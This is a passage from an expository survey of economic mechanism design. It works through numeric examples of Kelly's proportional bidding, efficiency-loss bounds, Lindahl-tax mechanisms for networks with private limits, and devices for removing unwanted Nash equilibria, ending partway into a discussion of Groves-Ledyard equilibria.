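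Suppose the three people divide 12 units, and person i values a share of d units at Aᵢd − d², with the same A's as before. Total value is highest when their marginal values are equal, which happens at shares of 4, 1 and 7. Each marginal value is then 14, and the total value is 234. Kelly's rule reaches this allocation if everyone treats the price as fixed. At a price of 14 they want these shares, and their bids of 56, 14 and 98 add up to 168, or 14 per unit.

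But person 3 can do better by bidding less, because a lower bid also lowers the price. Bidding 98 leaves person 3 with 147 − 98 = 49. Bidding 50 buys 5 units, worth 115, and leaves 115 − 50 = 65.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, analyse what happens when all users anticipate their effect on the price. If the others' bids add up to S, a user who bids w gets Cw/(w + S) units. Raising the bid by a small amount raises the share by CS/(w + S)² times that amount, so at the best bid

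U′(d) × CS/(w + S)² = 1,

where U′(d) is the user's marginal value. Since S/(w + S) is the fraction of the capacity that goes to the others, or 1 − d/C, this becomes

U′(d)(1 − d/C) = p, where p = (w + S)/C is the price.

Price-takers would set U′(d) equal to p. Users who anticipate their effect on the price hold back, and those with larger shares hold back more. In the example, this lowers the price from 14 to about 9.1. Johari and Tsitsiklis, following Bruce Hajek and Ganesh Gopalakrishnan, prove that there is exactly one Nash equilibrium when there are two or more users.

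| Person | Optimal share | Value | Share at equilibrium | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 72 | 4.10 | 73.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 2.35 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 147 | 5.55 | 124.6 |
| Total | 12 | 234 | 12 | 230.1 |

### The worst case is a loss of one quarter

The loss in the example is under 2 per cent. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the loss never exceeds 25 per cent when value functions are concave and increasing, however many users there are. The worst case has one user who values d units at d and many who value them at d/2, sharing a capacity of 1.

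The optimum gives everything to the first user, for a total value of 1. At equilibrium, the first user's share d₁ satisfies 1 − d₁ = p, and each small user's share d satisfies ½(1 − d) = p. As the number of small users grows, d shrinks towards zero, so p approaches ½. The first user's share then approaches half the capacity, and the total value approaches ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. With one small user the total is 5/6, and with ten it is 16/21, or about 0.76.

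To see why nothing worse can happen, replace every value function by a straight line through zero that has the same slope at the equilibrium share. The equilibrium stays the same, and because the original functions are concave, the change can only make the equilibrium look worse compared with the optimum. By the equilibrium condition, slopes equal p/(1 − d), so the user with the steepest line has the largest share. Measure money so that this slope is 1. The optimum is then worth 1, and p = 1 − d₁. Every other user with a positive share has a slope of at least p, so the total value at equilibrium is at least

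d₁ + (1 − d₁)².

This is smallest at d₁ = ½, where it equals ¾.

The bound also holds for networks in which users bid separately on each link along their routes, but only if the mechanism is modified. If only one user bids on a link, any positive bid wins all of it, so that user always wants to bid a little less and there may be no equilibrium. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting users request capacity without paying on links where the others pay nothing. When supply can grow at a cost, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, put the largest possible efficiency loss at about 34 per cent.

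### Letting the price differ between users

The single price causes the loss, not the shortness of the bids. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, consider all rules in which each user submits a number that selects a demand curve from a fixed family, and one price then clears the market. They assume that payoffs are concave for users who anticipate the price, and that users can ask for any quantity at any price. Under these assumptions, every such rule divides the capacity in proportion to the bids, and only Kelly's limits the worst loss to 25 per cent. They also note that as long as the designer can set only one price, giving bidders more freedom can make the guarantee worse.

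If each user may face a different price, one number per user is enough for full efficiency. Johari and Tsitsiklis use each user's number to select a stand-in value function, then run a VCG mechanism as if the stand-ins were true. Users can't describe their real values this way, so honesty cannot be a dominant strategy. But they can pick a stand-in that matches their true marginal value at the share they end up with, which is enough for efficiency, as it was with Groves and Ledyard's messages.

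*VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods* (Yang and Hajek, 2007) applies the same idea by combining VCG with Kelly's one-number bids. A simple version uses w ln d as the stand-in valuation for a user who bids w. The shares are then proportional to the bids, as in Kelly's rule, but a user pays S ln((w + S)/S), where S is again the total of the others' bids. The marginal price of capacity is then (w + S)/C for every user, the total of the bids divided by the capacity, so all users have the same marginal value at equilibrium.

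In the example, the equilibrium bids are 56, 14 and 98, the same bids that price-takers would have made under Kelly's rule. The shares are the optimal 4, 1 and 7, and the payments are about 45.4, 13.4 and 61.3. If person 3 cut their bid to 50, their payoff would fall from about 85.7 to 77.3.

Achieving efficiency means giving up budget balance. The payments total about 120, which is fine if a seller owns the capacity but wasteful if the three people own it together. Yang and Hajek show that the choice of stand-in functions affects this total, and that one family of them can maximise or minimise the seller's revenue.

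There can also be inefficient equilibria. Suppose person 3 bids 264 and the others bid nothing. Person 3 gets all 12 units and pays nothing, because the others bid zero. Persons 1 and 2 would have to pay at least 22 per unit to get any capacity, which is more than it is worth to them. Nobody gains by changing their bid, but the total value is 192 instead of 234. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that an efficient equilibrium always exists and give conditions under which all equilibria are efficient. *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation* (Yang and Hajek, 2006) proves that a proportional rule with unequal prices has a single equilibrium under mild conditions on the value functions. In the example, the inefficient equilibrium would disappear if a second person were willing to pay any price for a first small amount of capacity.

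### Asking for prices as well

Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints*, argue that the one-number rules can't rule out such equilibria, and have users report more to eliminate them. Each user sends a demand and, for every limit that affects them, the price they think the others should pay for it. A user whose data crosses ten links sends eleven numbers. In 2010, Rahul Jain and Jean Walrand had proposed a mechanism for capacity on Internet routes in which buyers name a price per unit as well as a quantity.

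The price reports match a standard description of the optimum. A planner who knew everything could set a price for each limit, with a price of zero for limits that don't bind, so that every user's marginal value equals the total price of the capacity each unit takes up. In the 12-unit example, the price is 14. Sinha and Anastasopoulos design the taxes so that all equilibria satisfy these conditions. They prove that every equilibrium is optimal, that nobody is worse off for taking part, and that the payments add up to zero at equilibrium. Their theorem assumes strictly concave values, at least two users competing for the capacity under each limit, and an optimum that gives everyone something. It would not apply if the three people had 9 units to divide, because the optimal shares would be 3, 0 and 6.

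Designers can also reach exact optimality with bids alone if users' preferences are simple enough. In *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (Plaut, 2019), users care only about how much data they can send along a fixed path, and they bid on its links with tokens that have no other use. Each link divides its capacity in proportion to the bids. Plaut raises each of a user's bids to a power and limits the sum of the results, instead of limiting the sum of the bids. The power determines how strongly the outcome favours users with little bandwidth over the total amount sent. For almost every such goal, all Nash equilibria are optimal. Plaut leaves open whether this holds when the goal is to maximise the plain total.

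## Networks in which each user's limits are private

Engineers who divide a link's capacity normally know how much there is, but a user may be the only one who knows how much battery a phone has left or how much a workshop can produce. A user who gains by understating such a limit will not report it honestly. Sharma and Teneketzis designed their mechanism for this case. Users' messages contain nothing about their limits, but every equilibrium satisfies those limits.

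### Who affects whom

In this network, user i chooses an action aᵢ from a range that only user i knows. The others know only that the range is a bounded interval that includes zero, so user i can always do nothing.

Each user's action affects that user and some of the others, and one user can affect another without being affected in return. For example, a base station sends strong signals to distant phones, and phones near the station pick them up as interference. The weak signals it sends to nearby phones fade before they reach the distant ones.

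A user's utility depends on every action that affects that user. It is minus infinity if the user's own action is outside its allowed range, so the limit becomes part of the user's preferences. The planner's problem of maximising total utility always has a solution because the ranges are bounded and include their end points.

### A separate circle for each action

The mechanism handles one action at a time. Number the people an action affects 1, 2, …, n around a circle, so that person 1 comes after person n. Each of them sends two numbers about the action: a proposed level bᵢ, which can be any number, even a negative one, and a price pᵢ of zero or more. The action is the average of the proposals,

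x = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)/n,

and person i's tax for it is

(pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₂)x + pᵢ(bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁)² − pᵢ₊₁(bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ₊₂)².

A person's tax for each action is a personal price times the level of the action, plus a penalty for disagreeing with the next person, minus a rebate equal to the next person's own penalty. Their total tax is the sum of these amounts over all the actions that affect them.

Hurwicz's two-number rule has the same three parts. The price here includes no share of an outside cost, because whoever takes an action bears its cost and counts it in their utility. But Sharma and Teneketzis point out that a designer can't use Hurwicz's rule for the whole network and let an action's effect on some users shrink to zero, because the budget would no longer balance. With four people in one circle, the personal prices are p₂ − p₃, p₃ − p₄, p₄ − p₁ and p₁ − p₂, which add up to zero. If the action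 doesn't affect person 4, who then pays nothing, the other three prices add up to p₂ − p₁. Separate circles solve this problem because everyone in a circle pays or receives tax for that circle's action.

They also shorten the messages. If each of 100 phones picks up five signals, including its own, the phones send 1,000 numbers in total, compared with 20,000 if every phone had to report on every signal.

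### Why every equilibrium is optimal

The taxes add up to zero whatever messages users send, because the price reports cancel around each circle, as in Hurwicz's rule, and each user's penalty is paid to another user as a rebate.

Every equilibrium action is also feasible. Suppose the workshop in the three-person example can make at most 7 units, and persons 2 and 3 both propose 9. Person 1, who runs the workshop, can propose 3, which brings the average down to 7. Since proposals can be any number, a user can always bring its own action back into range this way. An action outside the range is worth minus infinity to the user who would have to take it, so no equilibrium includes one, and nobody else needs to know the limit.

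The penalties vanish at equilibrium because, as in Hurwicz's rule, anyone who disagrees with the next person reports a price of zero. The rebates vanish with them. For each action, each person pays only their personal price times the action's level, and the other people's reports determine that price.

A person who reports prices of zero can also move the actions that affect them to any levels at these personal prices, without a penalty. They could set all of these actions to zero and pay nothing, so at equilibrium nobody is worse off than with no actions and no taxes.

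Let lᵢⱼ be user i's price for user j's action, a* the equilibrium actions and a′ any other feasible actions. Since user i could have moved to a′ but didn't gain by it,

uᵢ(a*) − Σⱼ lᵢⱼa*ⱼ ≥ uᵢ(a′) − Σⱼ lᵢⱼa′ⱼ.

When these inequalities are added up for all users, the payments cancel because the personal prices for each action add up to zero. Total utility is therefore at least as large under a* as under a′, so the equilibrium is optimal. Sharma and Teneketzis prove this with the standard calculus conditions for a constrained optimum, which require concave utilities, but adding the inequalities works for utilities of any shape.

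### Why every optimum has an equilibrium

The converse does need concavity. At an optimal set of actions, let each person's price for an action equal its marginal utility to them. If the action lies inside its range, these prices add up to zero, since otherwise a small change would raise total utility. If the action is at its upper limit, they may add up to more than zero. The excess is the limit's shadow price, which is what the group would gain from loosening the limit by one unit. Subtracting it from the price of the person who has the limit makes the prices add up to zero again. With concave utilities, the optimal actions are then each person's favourite at their own prices.

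These prices give an equilibrium in which everyone proposes the optimal levels and the price reports satisfy pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₂ = lᵢ around each circle. Such reports exist because the lᵢ add up to zero. They can all be made positive, since adding the same number to every report leaves the differences unchanged. Nobody gains by changing their message, because a different proposal would only move the action away from their favourite level and perhaps add a penalty.

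The mechanism can therefore reach every optimal set of actions, but not every division of the gains, because its equilibrium taxes are always Lindahl taxes.

### The workshop with and without a limit

Suppose person 1 makes the good and pays the cost of 12 per unit, while persons 2 and 3 take no action. Person 1's utility from x units is 22x − x² − 12x, or 10x − x². The others' utilities are 16x − x² and 28x − x², so total utility is 54x − 3x². As before, the optimum is 9 units with a surplus of 243.

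The marginal utilities at 9 units are 10 − 18 = −8, 16 − 18 = −2 and 28 − 18 = 10, which sum to zero. If everyone proposes 9 and the price reports are 10, 0 and 8, the personal prices are 0 − 8 = −8, 8 − 10 = −2 and 10 − 0 = 10, as required.

| Person | Utility of 9 units | Price per unit | Tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −8 | −72 | 81 |
| 2 | 63 | −2 | −18 | 81 |
| 3 | 171 | 10 | 90 | 81 |
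| Total | 243 | 0 | 0 | 243 |

Person 3 could get 10 units by proposing 12 and reporting a price of zero. But 10 units are worth 180 to person 3 and would cost 100, which leaves 80 instead of 81.

If person 1 can make no more than 7 units and nobody else knows it, the messages above no longer form an equilibrium, because they call for 9 units. Person 1 would propose 3 and cut their price report to zero, because a report of 10 would bring a penalty of 10 × 6² = 360 for disagreeing with person 2. Person 3 would then face a penalty of 8 × 6² = 288 for disagreeing with person 1, so the messages would have to change again. They can form an equilibrium only at 7 units, the optimum under the limit.

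At 7 units, the marginal utilities of persons 2 and 3 are 2 and 14. Neither has a limit, so these must be their prices, and person 1's price must be −16 for the three prices to add up to zero. Everybody proposes 7, and the price reports can be 14, 0 and 16.

| Person | Utility of 7 units | Price per unit | Tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −16 | −112 | 133 |
| 2 | 63 | 2 | 14 | 49 |
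| 3 | 147 | 14 | 98 | 49 |
| Total | 231 | 0 | 0 | 231 |

The price of −16 per unit is the sum of person 1's marginal utility at 7 units, which is −4, and a shadow price of −12, because one more unit of capacity would be worth about 12 to the group. At this price, person 1 would like to make 13 units, and so makes as many as capacity allows.

The limit raises person 1's payoff from 81 to 133 because the others now pay more for each unit. This also gives person 1 a reason to fake a limit. Person 1 would get about 146 by always behaving as if the workshop could make only 5.4 units, the same payoff as from pretending that A was 0.4.

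In an example from Sharma and Teneketzis, each of three users takes an action that harms the other two. With exponents of ½ and 2 in their formulas, user 1's utility is √a₁ − a₂² − a₃², the other users' utilities follow the same pattern, and each action must lie between 0 and 1. If each user maximised their own utility, all three would choose 1 and each would get −1. The planner would set every action to ¼, which maximises √a − 2a², and each user would get ⅜.

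At equilibrium, each user pays 1 per unit of its own action and receives ½ per unit of each of the other two users' actions. These amounts cancel, so each user's net tax is zero, but the prices still lead each user to stop at ¼.

### What the mechanism requires

Every action must affect at least three users. In a circle of two, counting two places ahead leads back to the same user, so each user's reports would influence their own prices. In the cellular network, even the weakest signal must reach two phones besides the one it is meant for.

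Some other assumptions hold only approximately in the applications. The model allows any quantity in a continuous range, but advertisers buy whole numbers of displays. Sharma and Teneketzis describe their measure of phone reception quality as close to concave. They also assume that the network stays the same while people adjust their messages, although a stronger signal may reach more phones.

The mechanism also depends on a neutral operator, which knows who affects whom but not the users' utilities or limits, and gains nothing from the outcome. Users could calculate their own actions and taxes from the messages that concern them, but others might not have heard the same messages and so could not check a selfish user's calculations. The operator hears every message, so it can calculate the results itself or check that each user has followed the rules.

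The operator also collects and distributes the payments. In the first version of the workshop example, person 3's 90 has to be split into 72 for person 1 and 18 for person 2, and users of a large network wouldn't know whom to pay. In the cellular network, the base station can do this job. In online advertising, the website that shows the ads earns money from them and so has a stake in the outcome, which is why Sharma and Teneketzis suggest a separate ad agency as the operator.

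Later mechanisms rely less on a centre that receives every message. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (2017) defines a mechanism as distributed if each user's allocation and tax depend only on its own message and those of its immediate neighbours. *Distributed Mechanism Design for Network Resource Allocation Problems* (2019) proves that every equilibrium of its mechanisms is optimal, leaves nobody worse off for taking part and needs no outside money, though it may produce a surplus. Somebody still has to check the users' calculations, because a user that calculates its own tax has a reason to misstate it.

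As with Hurwicz's rule, many equilibria lead to the same outcome. If people choose their reports from different equilibria, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Sharma and Teneketzis leave open whether there is a procedure for reaching an equilibrium, or whether a different mechanism with more stable equilibria is needed.

### When the manager knows the capacities

Under Teneketzis's supervision, Kakhbod (2012), in *Resource Allocation in Decentralized Systems with Strategic Agents*, studied networks in which less is private. In one, each user sends data along a fixed route over several links. The manager knows every route and link capacity, and only the users' utilities are private. Each user requests a data rate, which it receives, and names a price for each link on its route. For each link, it pays the average price named by the other users, and a small penalty discourages it from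 naming a different price.

The original tax also included a very large fine for every user with a positive request if the total requested on a link exceeded its capacity. Kakhbod and Teneketzis (2013) withdrew the fine in *Correction to "An Efficient Game Form for Unicast Service Provisioning"* after Achilleas Anastasopoulos pointed out an error. The fine made the tax jump, and the proof requires a tax that changes smoothly.

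The jump can lead to an inefficient equilibrium, as in the earlier example where three people divide 12 units of capacity. The optimal shares are 4, 1 and 7, and the price is 14. Suppose instead that each person requests 4 units and names a price of 8. Their marginal values are then 14, 8 and 20, so nobody wants less at that price. Persons 1 and 3 want more, but any increase would trigger the fine. This is therefore an equilibrium, and its total value is 216 instead of the optimal 234.

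The corrected tax for using a link is

Pxᵢ + (pᵢ − P − z)² − 2P(pᵢ − P)e/γ,

plus an amount that user i can't influence. Here xᵢ is the user's request, P is the average of the other users' prices, e is total requests minus capacity, and γ is a positive constant. The term z is proportional to e if requests exceed the capacity and zero otherwise. A user who requests slightly more than before can raise its price report by z and pay only about P per extra unit. Persons 1 and 3 would therefore ask for more at a price of 8, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

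Requests still fit within the capacity at every equilibrium. A user's best price report satisfies pᵢ − P = z + Pe/γ, where P is the average of the other users' prices. If requests exceeded the capacity, the right-hand side would be positive for every user, so each would have to name a higher price than the average of the others, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, if some capacity is left over, its price must be zero. Otherwise, users pay the same price and request the amount at which their marginal value equals it, as the optimum requires.

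A manager who knows the capacities can also scale requests down until they fit, even before an equilibrium is reached. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2013) do this in *Mechanism design for resource allocation in networks with intergroup competition*, for users who receive the same film at different qualities. A link carries each film only once, at the highest quality requested by anyone beyond it, so viewers of the same film share capacity while competing with viewers of other films. A manager who doesn't know the limits can't scale requests down this way.

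### Choosing from a numbered list

Kakhbod's thesis also covers wireless users who each divide a fixed amount of power among several frequency bands, in fixed steps. The designer numbers the finitely many ways the group can do this, and each user proposes one of these numbers and a price. The outcome is the allocation whose number is the average of the proposed numbers, rounded up. The tax has almost the same three parts as the tax in Sharma and Teneketzis's rule. Kakhbod proves that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the Lindahl outcomes, without assuming that utilities are concave or quasi-linear.

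Without concavity, there may be no Lindahl outcome. Suppose there are three options. Person 1 values them at 10, 0 and 10, and the other two people each value them at 0, 30 and 0. Option 2 is best for the group, with a total value of 60 against 10 for each of the others. Each person pays a fixed price per step along the list, and no such price makes person 1 prefer option 2 to both option 1 and option 3. No prices that add up to zero make everyone choose option 1, or everyone choose option 3, so there is no Lindahl outcome.

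If the best option came last on the list, prices of −12, 6 and 6 per step would make it everyone's favourite. But a designer who doesn't know people's values can't tell which option to put last.

In this network, users also need to know how strongly one another's signals reach them, and a rival might distort the measurement. Kakhbod proposes that before the mechanism starts, one user's transmitter and another's receiver send each other test signals at an agreed strength, and both report what they received to a neutral agent. Assuming signals fade equally in both directions, the reports should match. If they don't, both users are excluded, which deters cheating as long as users gain from taking part.

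### Private burdens on shared resources

In Sharma and Teneketzis's network, each private limit applies to one user's own action. How much a user takes from a shared resource may also be private. Zhang and Huang (2019), in *Efficient Network Sharing with Asymmetric Constraint Information*, give the example of a company that sells capacity on a link to one customer. If the planner believes the company's reports, the company can increase its profit by understating its capacity, because the price rises enough to outweigh the smaller quantity sold. It can also gain by exaggerating how much data is lost in transit.

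Zhang and Huang avoid asking for this information by allocating budgets instead of actions. For each shared resource with capacity c, each of the n users requests a budget rᵢ and names a price. User i's budget is

rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ − c)/n,

so the budgets always add up to c. The user pays the price named by the next user in a circle for each unit of its budget above an equal share, or receives that price for each unit below it. It also pays a penalty equal to the square of the difference between its own price and the next user's. It can then take any action that stays within its budget.

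When the three people divide 12 units, the equilibrium budgets are 4, 1 and 7 and the price is 14. Each person's tax is the price times the difference between their budget and an equal share of 4, so the taxes are 0, −42 and 42. Suppose person 3's equipment can handle only 5 units, and only person 3 knows this. Person 3 then requests 5, the price falls to 12, the budgets become 5, 2 and 5, and the taxes become 12, −24 and 12. The total value is 228, the most possible with this limit. Similarly, a user who loses some of its data on the way can request a larger budget without telling anyone why.

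The proof that every equilibrium is optimal assumes that utilities are strictly concave and that the planner or another user can see how much of each resource a user has consumed. If a user exceeds their budget, the others can't use all of theirs, so they have a reason to report it. The solution concept is generalised Nash equilibrium, in which the actions open to each user can depend on what the others send.

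For networks in which nobody can observe consumption, Zhang and Huang propose a second mechanism, in which users repeatedly report their demands, prices and marginal utilities. Its taxes are similar to VCG taxes and make each user's final payoff rise and fall with the group's total utility. If the step size is small enough and the other users follow the prescribed steps, no user gains by deviating. As with VCG, the budget generally doesn't balance. In an example where phones share their internet connections and each has its own energy budget, both mechanisms raised total utility by 34 per cent compared with no cooperation.

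## Removing unwanted equilibria

The same rules may have other equilibria besides the optimum, so proving that the optimum is an equilibrium doesn't show that people will end up there. For example, if the planner carries out the Lindahl allocation for any list of A's that at least two people report, a lie that all three tell is an equilibrium, just as the truth is. If everyone overstates each A by 12, the planner provides 15 units instead of 9, and each person gets 45 instead of 81. All three would prefer the truthful outcome, but no one can change the outcome alone.

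### Rewarding a whistle-blower

Monotonicity guarantees a whistle-blower, and the planner can let this person overturn a false report by offering a test allocation that they would want only if the report is false.

Personal prices make test allocations easy to find. If everyone reports 34, 28 and 40, person 1's price is 4 per unit, and someone whose A is 34 would most prefer 15 units at that price. The planner can therefore safely let person 1 ask for any other quantity at 4 per unit. Person 1, whose true A is lower, would ask for 9 units and get a payoff of 81 instead of 45.

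The person who objects to a false report need not be harmed by it. Suppose all three report A's of 22, 10 and 28, which is wrong only about person 2. The planner then provides 8 units at prices of 6, −6 and 12, and the payoffs are 64, 112 and 64. Persons 1 and 3 each lose 17 compared with the truth, but the planner can't let them object. Their own A's are as reported, so any objection they would gain from now would also benefit them if person 2's A really were 10, and it would then overturn the correct outcome.

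Only person 2 can be the whistle-blower. At −6 per unit, person 2 would like 11 units, which would give a payoff of 121. Somebody with A = 10 would get 55 from 11 units and 64 from 8, so the planner can allow the objection. Person 2 therefore has a reason to object to the lie, which gives 112, even though the truth would give only 81.

The objection must not be an equilibrium either, since 11 units give a surplus of only 231. The mechanism needs further rules so that a disputed report is never an equilibrium.

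### Naming the highest number

Many proofs use an integer game to remove unwanted equilibria. Each person includes a whole number in their message, and if more than one person dissents, whoever named the highest number chooses the outcome. Suppose the rules cap each person's tax at 200. If person 1 won, they would take 200 from each of the others and buy 5 units, for a payoff of 425. Any loser can win by naming a higher number, so a dispute is never an equilibrium.

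Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, calls this kind of device "tail-chasing". It works only because there is always a better number to name, so nobody has a best reply. The proof takes this lack of an equilibrium to mean that people would stay out of the contest. But if three neighbours did start naming numbers, they would have to stop somewhere, and one of them would win. If person 2 won, the group would get 2 units and a surplus of 96.

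*Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, by Jackson, shows how much rewarding the highest number can appear to achieve. If the designer assumes only that people avoid dominated messages, and preferences meet a basic condition, then for any goal there is a mechanism with such rewards that implements it. Without these rewards, a goal with one outcome per state is attainable only if honesty can be a dominant strategy. As Maskin and Sjöström explain, Jackson's remedy is to require that every dominated message be dominated by one that is not itself dominated, which rules out contests where players can always name a higher number.

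### Random messages

The third rule of Maskin's general mechanism has a finite version, the modulo game, in which a remainder determines the winner. A loser can always win by changing their own number, so no definite choice of numbers is an equilibrium.

But people might choose at random. If everybody names 1, 2 and 3 with probability one third each, then each person has a one in three chance of winning no matter which number they name, so nobody gains by changing. This is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which people send messages with certain probabilities. The results below are for taxes capped at 200, with each person announcing their own favourite outcome.

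| Winner | Units | Payoff of person 1 | Payoff of person 2 | Payoff of person 3 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 425 | −145 | −85 | 195 |
| Person 2 | 2 | −160 | 404 | −148 | 96 |
| Person 3 | 8 | −88 | −136 | 464 | 240 |
| Average | 5 | 59 | 41 | 77 | 177 |

Everybody expects less than the 81 they would get from the Lindahl allocation.

Mezzetti and Renou argue that mixed equilibria matter even if neighbours don't roll dice to choose their messages, because the probabilities can describe what other people expect when each person makes a definite choice. They add that almost every mixed equilibrium is close to an equilibrium without randomness in a game where people are slightly unsure of one another's preferences. In experiments, mixed equilibria also predict behaviour well in some kinds of games.

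Random messages can also deter whistle-blowers, because an objection that would benefit them against one lie might hurt them against another. Maskin and Sjöström describe a fix in which each person submits a list of objections, one for every announcement the others might agree on. The fix also needs integers with no upper limit, so it brings back the integer game.

Another response is to tolerate some mixed equilibria. *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* calls a mixed equilibrium "uncompelling" if its outcome is strictly worse for every participant than the desired one. Under a condition on the goal and the setting, it constructs a finite mechanism that does not require payments and whose only bad equilibria are uncompelling. The equilibrium in the table would be uncompelling.

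Mezzetti and Renou instead let the designer use mixed equilibria to reach desired outcomes. In their example, the players Row and Column each send the message 1 or 2.

| | Column sends 1 | Column sends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row sends 1 | a | b |
| Row sends 2 | d | c |

In state one, Row ranks the outcomes b, a, c, d and Column ranks them c, a, b, d. Row always does better by sending 1, and Column's best reply is 1, so the only equilibrium gives a. In state two, the rankings are a, d, c, b and c, d, a, b, and one equilibrium gives all four outcomes positive probability. The mechanism therefore implements the goal "only a in state one, anything in state two". This goal isn't monotonic, because both players rank b higher in state one than in state two, yet b is acceptable only in state two. For a goal with one outcome per state, though, Mezzetti and Renou's weaker condition is almost the same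 as Maskin's.

### Fines and cross-checks

A designer with money can replace the number games with fines. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) includes a simple mechanism of this kind for three or more people. Each person reports a single state. If exactly one person dissents, that person gets their test allocation, and the next person in a circle pays a large fine, which they can reduce or avoid by copying the dissenter. If more people dissent, anyone outside the largest group reporting the same state pays a fine. People therefore never disagree in a pure equilibrium, but this mechanism, too, has unwanted mixed equilibria.

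Their main mechanism removes those as well. Each person makes an own report, which gives only their own preferences, and a full report, which gives everybody's. The planner then draws two people at random, an announcer and a checker:

- If their full reports agree and the checker's own report implies no objection, the planner carries out the desired outcome for the reported state.
- If the full reports differ, or the checker's own report implies an objection, the planner usually carries out the checker's test allocation, or the announced outcome if there is none. With a small probability, the planner instead gives one of the two an item from a menu, according to that person's own report.
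- If the announcer's full report describes an impossible state, the planner always uses the menu.

The menu gives people a strict incentive to report honestly about themselves. In the three-person example, it could offer (A − 4)/2 units at 4 per unit to anyone who reports A. Person 1 would get 9 units and a payoff of 81 by truthfully reporting 22, but only 3 units and a payoff of 45 by reporting 10. An extra charge on everyone ensures that nobody wants the planner to use the menu.

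The fines apply to the full reports. If persons 1 and 2 disagree about person 2's preferences, person 2 pays a fine larger than any outcome could be worth. Person 1 pays the same fine unless person 1's version matches person 2's own report, in which case person 1 receives the money.

Suppose all three full reports say 34, 28 and 40, but person 1's honest own report is 22. Reporting 22 would produce an objection that benefits person 1, so person 1 won't send an own report that gives it up. Once there is an objection, the planner might use the menu, so everybody's own report has to be honest. Person 2 can then collect the fine from person 1 by correcting 34 to 22 in the full report. The same reasoning applies to every entry, so the full reports must all be true. But nobody has a test allocation worth choosing against true reports, so there can't be an objection. This is a contradiction, so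 the lie can't be an equilibrium.

This argument also covers random messages. Reporting honestly about oneself is never worse, whatever the others send, and is strictly better if there is any chance that the report will matter. Chen and colleagues prove that every equilibrium, mixed or not, gives the desired outcome and that nobody pays a fine. With at least three people and test allocations that use lotteries over the basic outcomes without extra payments, a modified mechanism can make the fines as small as the designer likes.

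The theorem covers every monotonic goal with one outcome per state when there are at least two people. Goals with several outcomes per state require at least three people. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, utility is quasi-linear, the planner can use lotteries and payments, and everybody knows the state. The result still holds if people are slightly unsure of the state.

Some restriction on preferences is unavoidable. In an example of Jackson's with two people and no money, the designer wants an outcome that is tied for last in both people's rankings in one state. This goal is monotonic, but any finite mechanism that achieves it in pure strategies also has an unwanted mixed equilibrium that sometimes gives both people something they prefer to that outcome.

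For neighbours or phones, the assumption that everybody knows the state is the greater obstacle. The mechanism also takes 12 numbers from the three people, compared with 3 under Walker's rule.

### Messages that depend on a shared signal

Signals may also link people's messages, as a traffic light links drivers' choices at a crossing. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating from the message that goes with their own signal, given what that signal implies about the others' messages. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a guarantee about all correlated equilibria is stronger than one about Nash equilibria alone.

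In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Soumen Banerjee, Yi-Chun Chen and Yifei Sun give such a guarantee for every monotonic goal with one outcome per state. They want it because some simple learning rules lead to correlated equilibria. Each person reports everyone's preferences twice, once as an announcement and once as a check on the announcements. The planner again draws an announcer and a checker, but may draw the same person for both.

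A person pays a large fine if someone else's check produces an objection to their announcement. Monotonicity guarantees a whistle-blower for every lie that would change the outcome, so this fine deters any lie that another person can expose. The difficult case is when person 2 announces a lie such as 22, 10 and 28, to which only person 2 can object. A second, very small fine gives the others a reason to report person 2's preferences truthfully in their checks. Those checks then show that person 2 would object to the announcement, so person 2 would pay the large fine and does better by telling the truth.

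The proof for this mechanism refers to a bet and a scoring rule that appear only in the version for goals with several outcomes. The argument works without them, because anyone still paying the small fine could avoid it by reporting honestly.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the mechanism can use lotteries and payments that enter utility linearly, and that the state is common knowledge among the participants. The three-person example would fit if the planner could list every possible A and the three people knew one another's A. The theorem does not cover people who know only their own preferences, although the paper includes a simulation of a buyer and seller of this kind.

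### Extra equilibria in Groves and Ledyard's rule

The tax rules that use one or two numbers per person need no such cross-checks, but they can also have unexpected equilibria. With quasi-linear utility, Groves and Ledyard's rule has only one equilibrium, because each person's message follows from the total, and only one total is optimal. There can be more than one equilibrium if the shared good affects how much people enjoy money.

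Suppose three identical people each have 72 to spend, and each person's utility is the quantity of the good multiplied by the money they have left. The most each would pay for one more unit is their remaining money divided by the quantity. These amounts add up to the unit cost of 12 when the quantity is 9, however the remaining money is divided. If everybody sends 3 under Groves and Ledyard's rule, each pays 36 and has a utility of 324.

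With a weight γ of 0.1, messages of −9, 9 and 9 are also an equilibrium. The low sender pays a penalty of 10.8, which goes to the others as rebates. This makes the low sender poorer, so they want less of the good, and makes the others richer, so they want more, which keeps their messages unequal. Bergstrom, Simon and Titus (1983), in *Counting Groves-Ledyard equilibria via degree theory*, proved that for preferences of this kind there is an unequal equilibrium for every group containing more than half of the people. These equilibria are all efficient, and there are three of them with three people and more than a billion with 31.

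Page and Tassier (2008), in *On the Existence and Stability of Inefficient Boundary Equilibria*, noticed that the count was wrong. Degree theory, a branch of mathematics that counts solutions, implies that a well-behaved game has an odd number of equilibria. But three unequal equilibria and one equal one make four. Page and Tassier found the missing ones at the edge of the range of messages. If the rules forbid messages below −15, the example has these three types:

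| Type of equilibrium | Messages | Units | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
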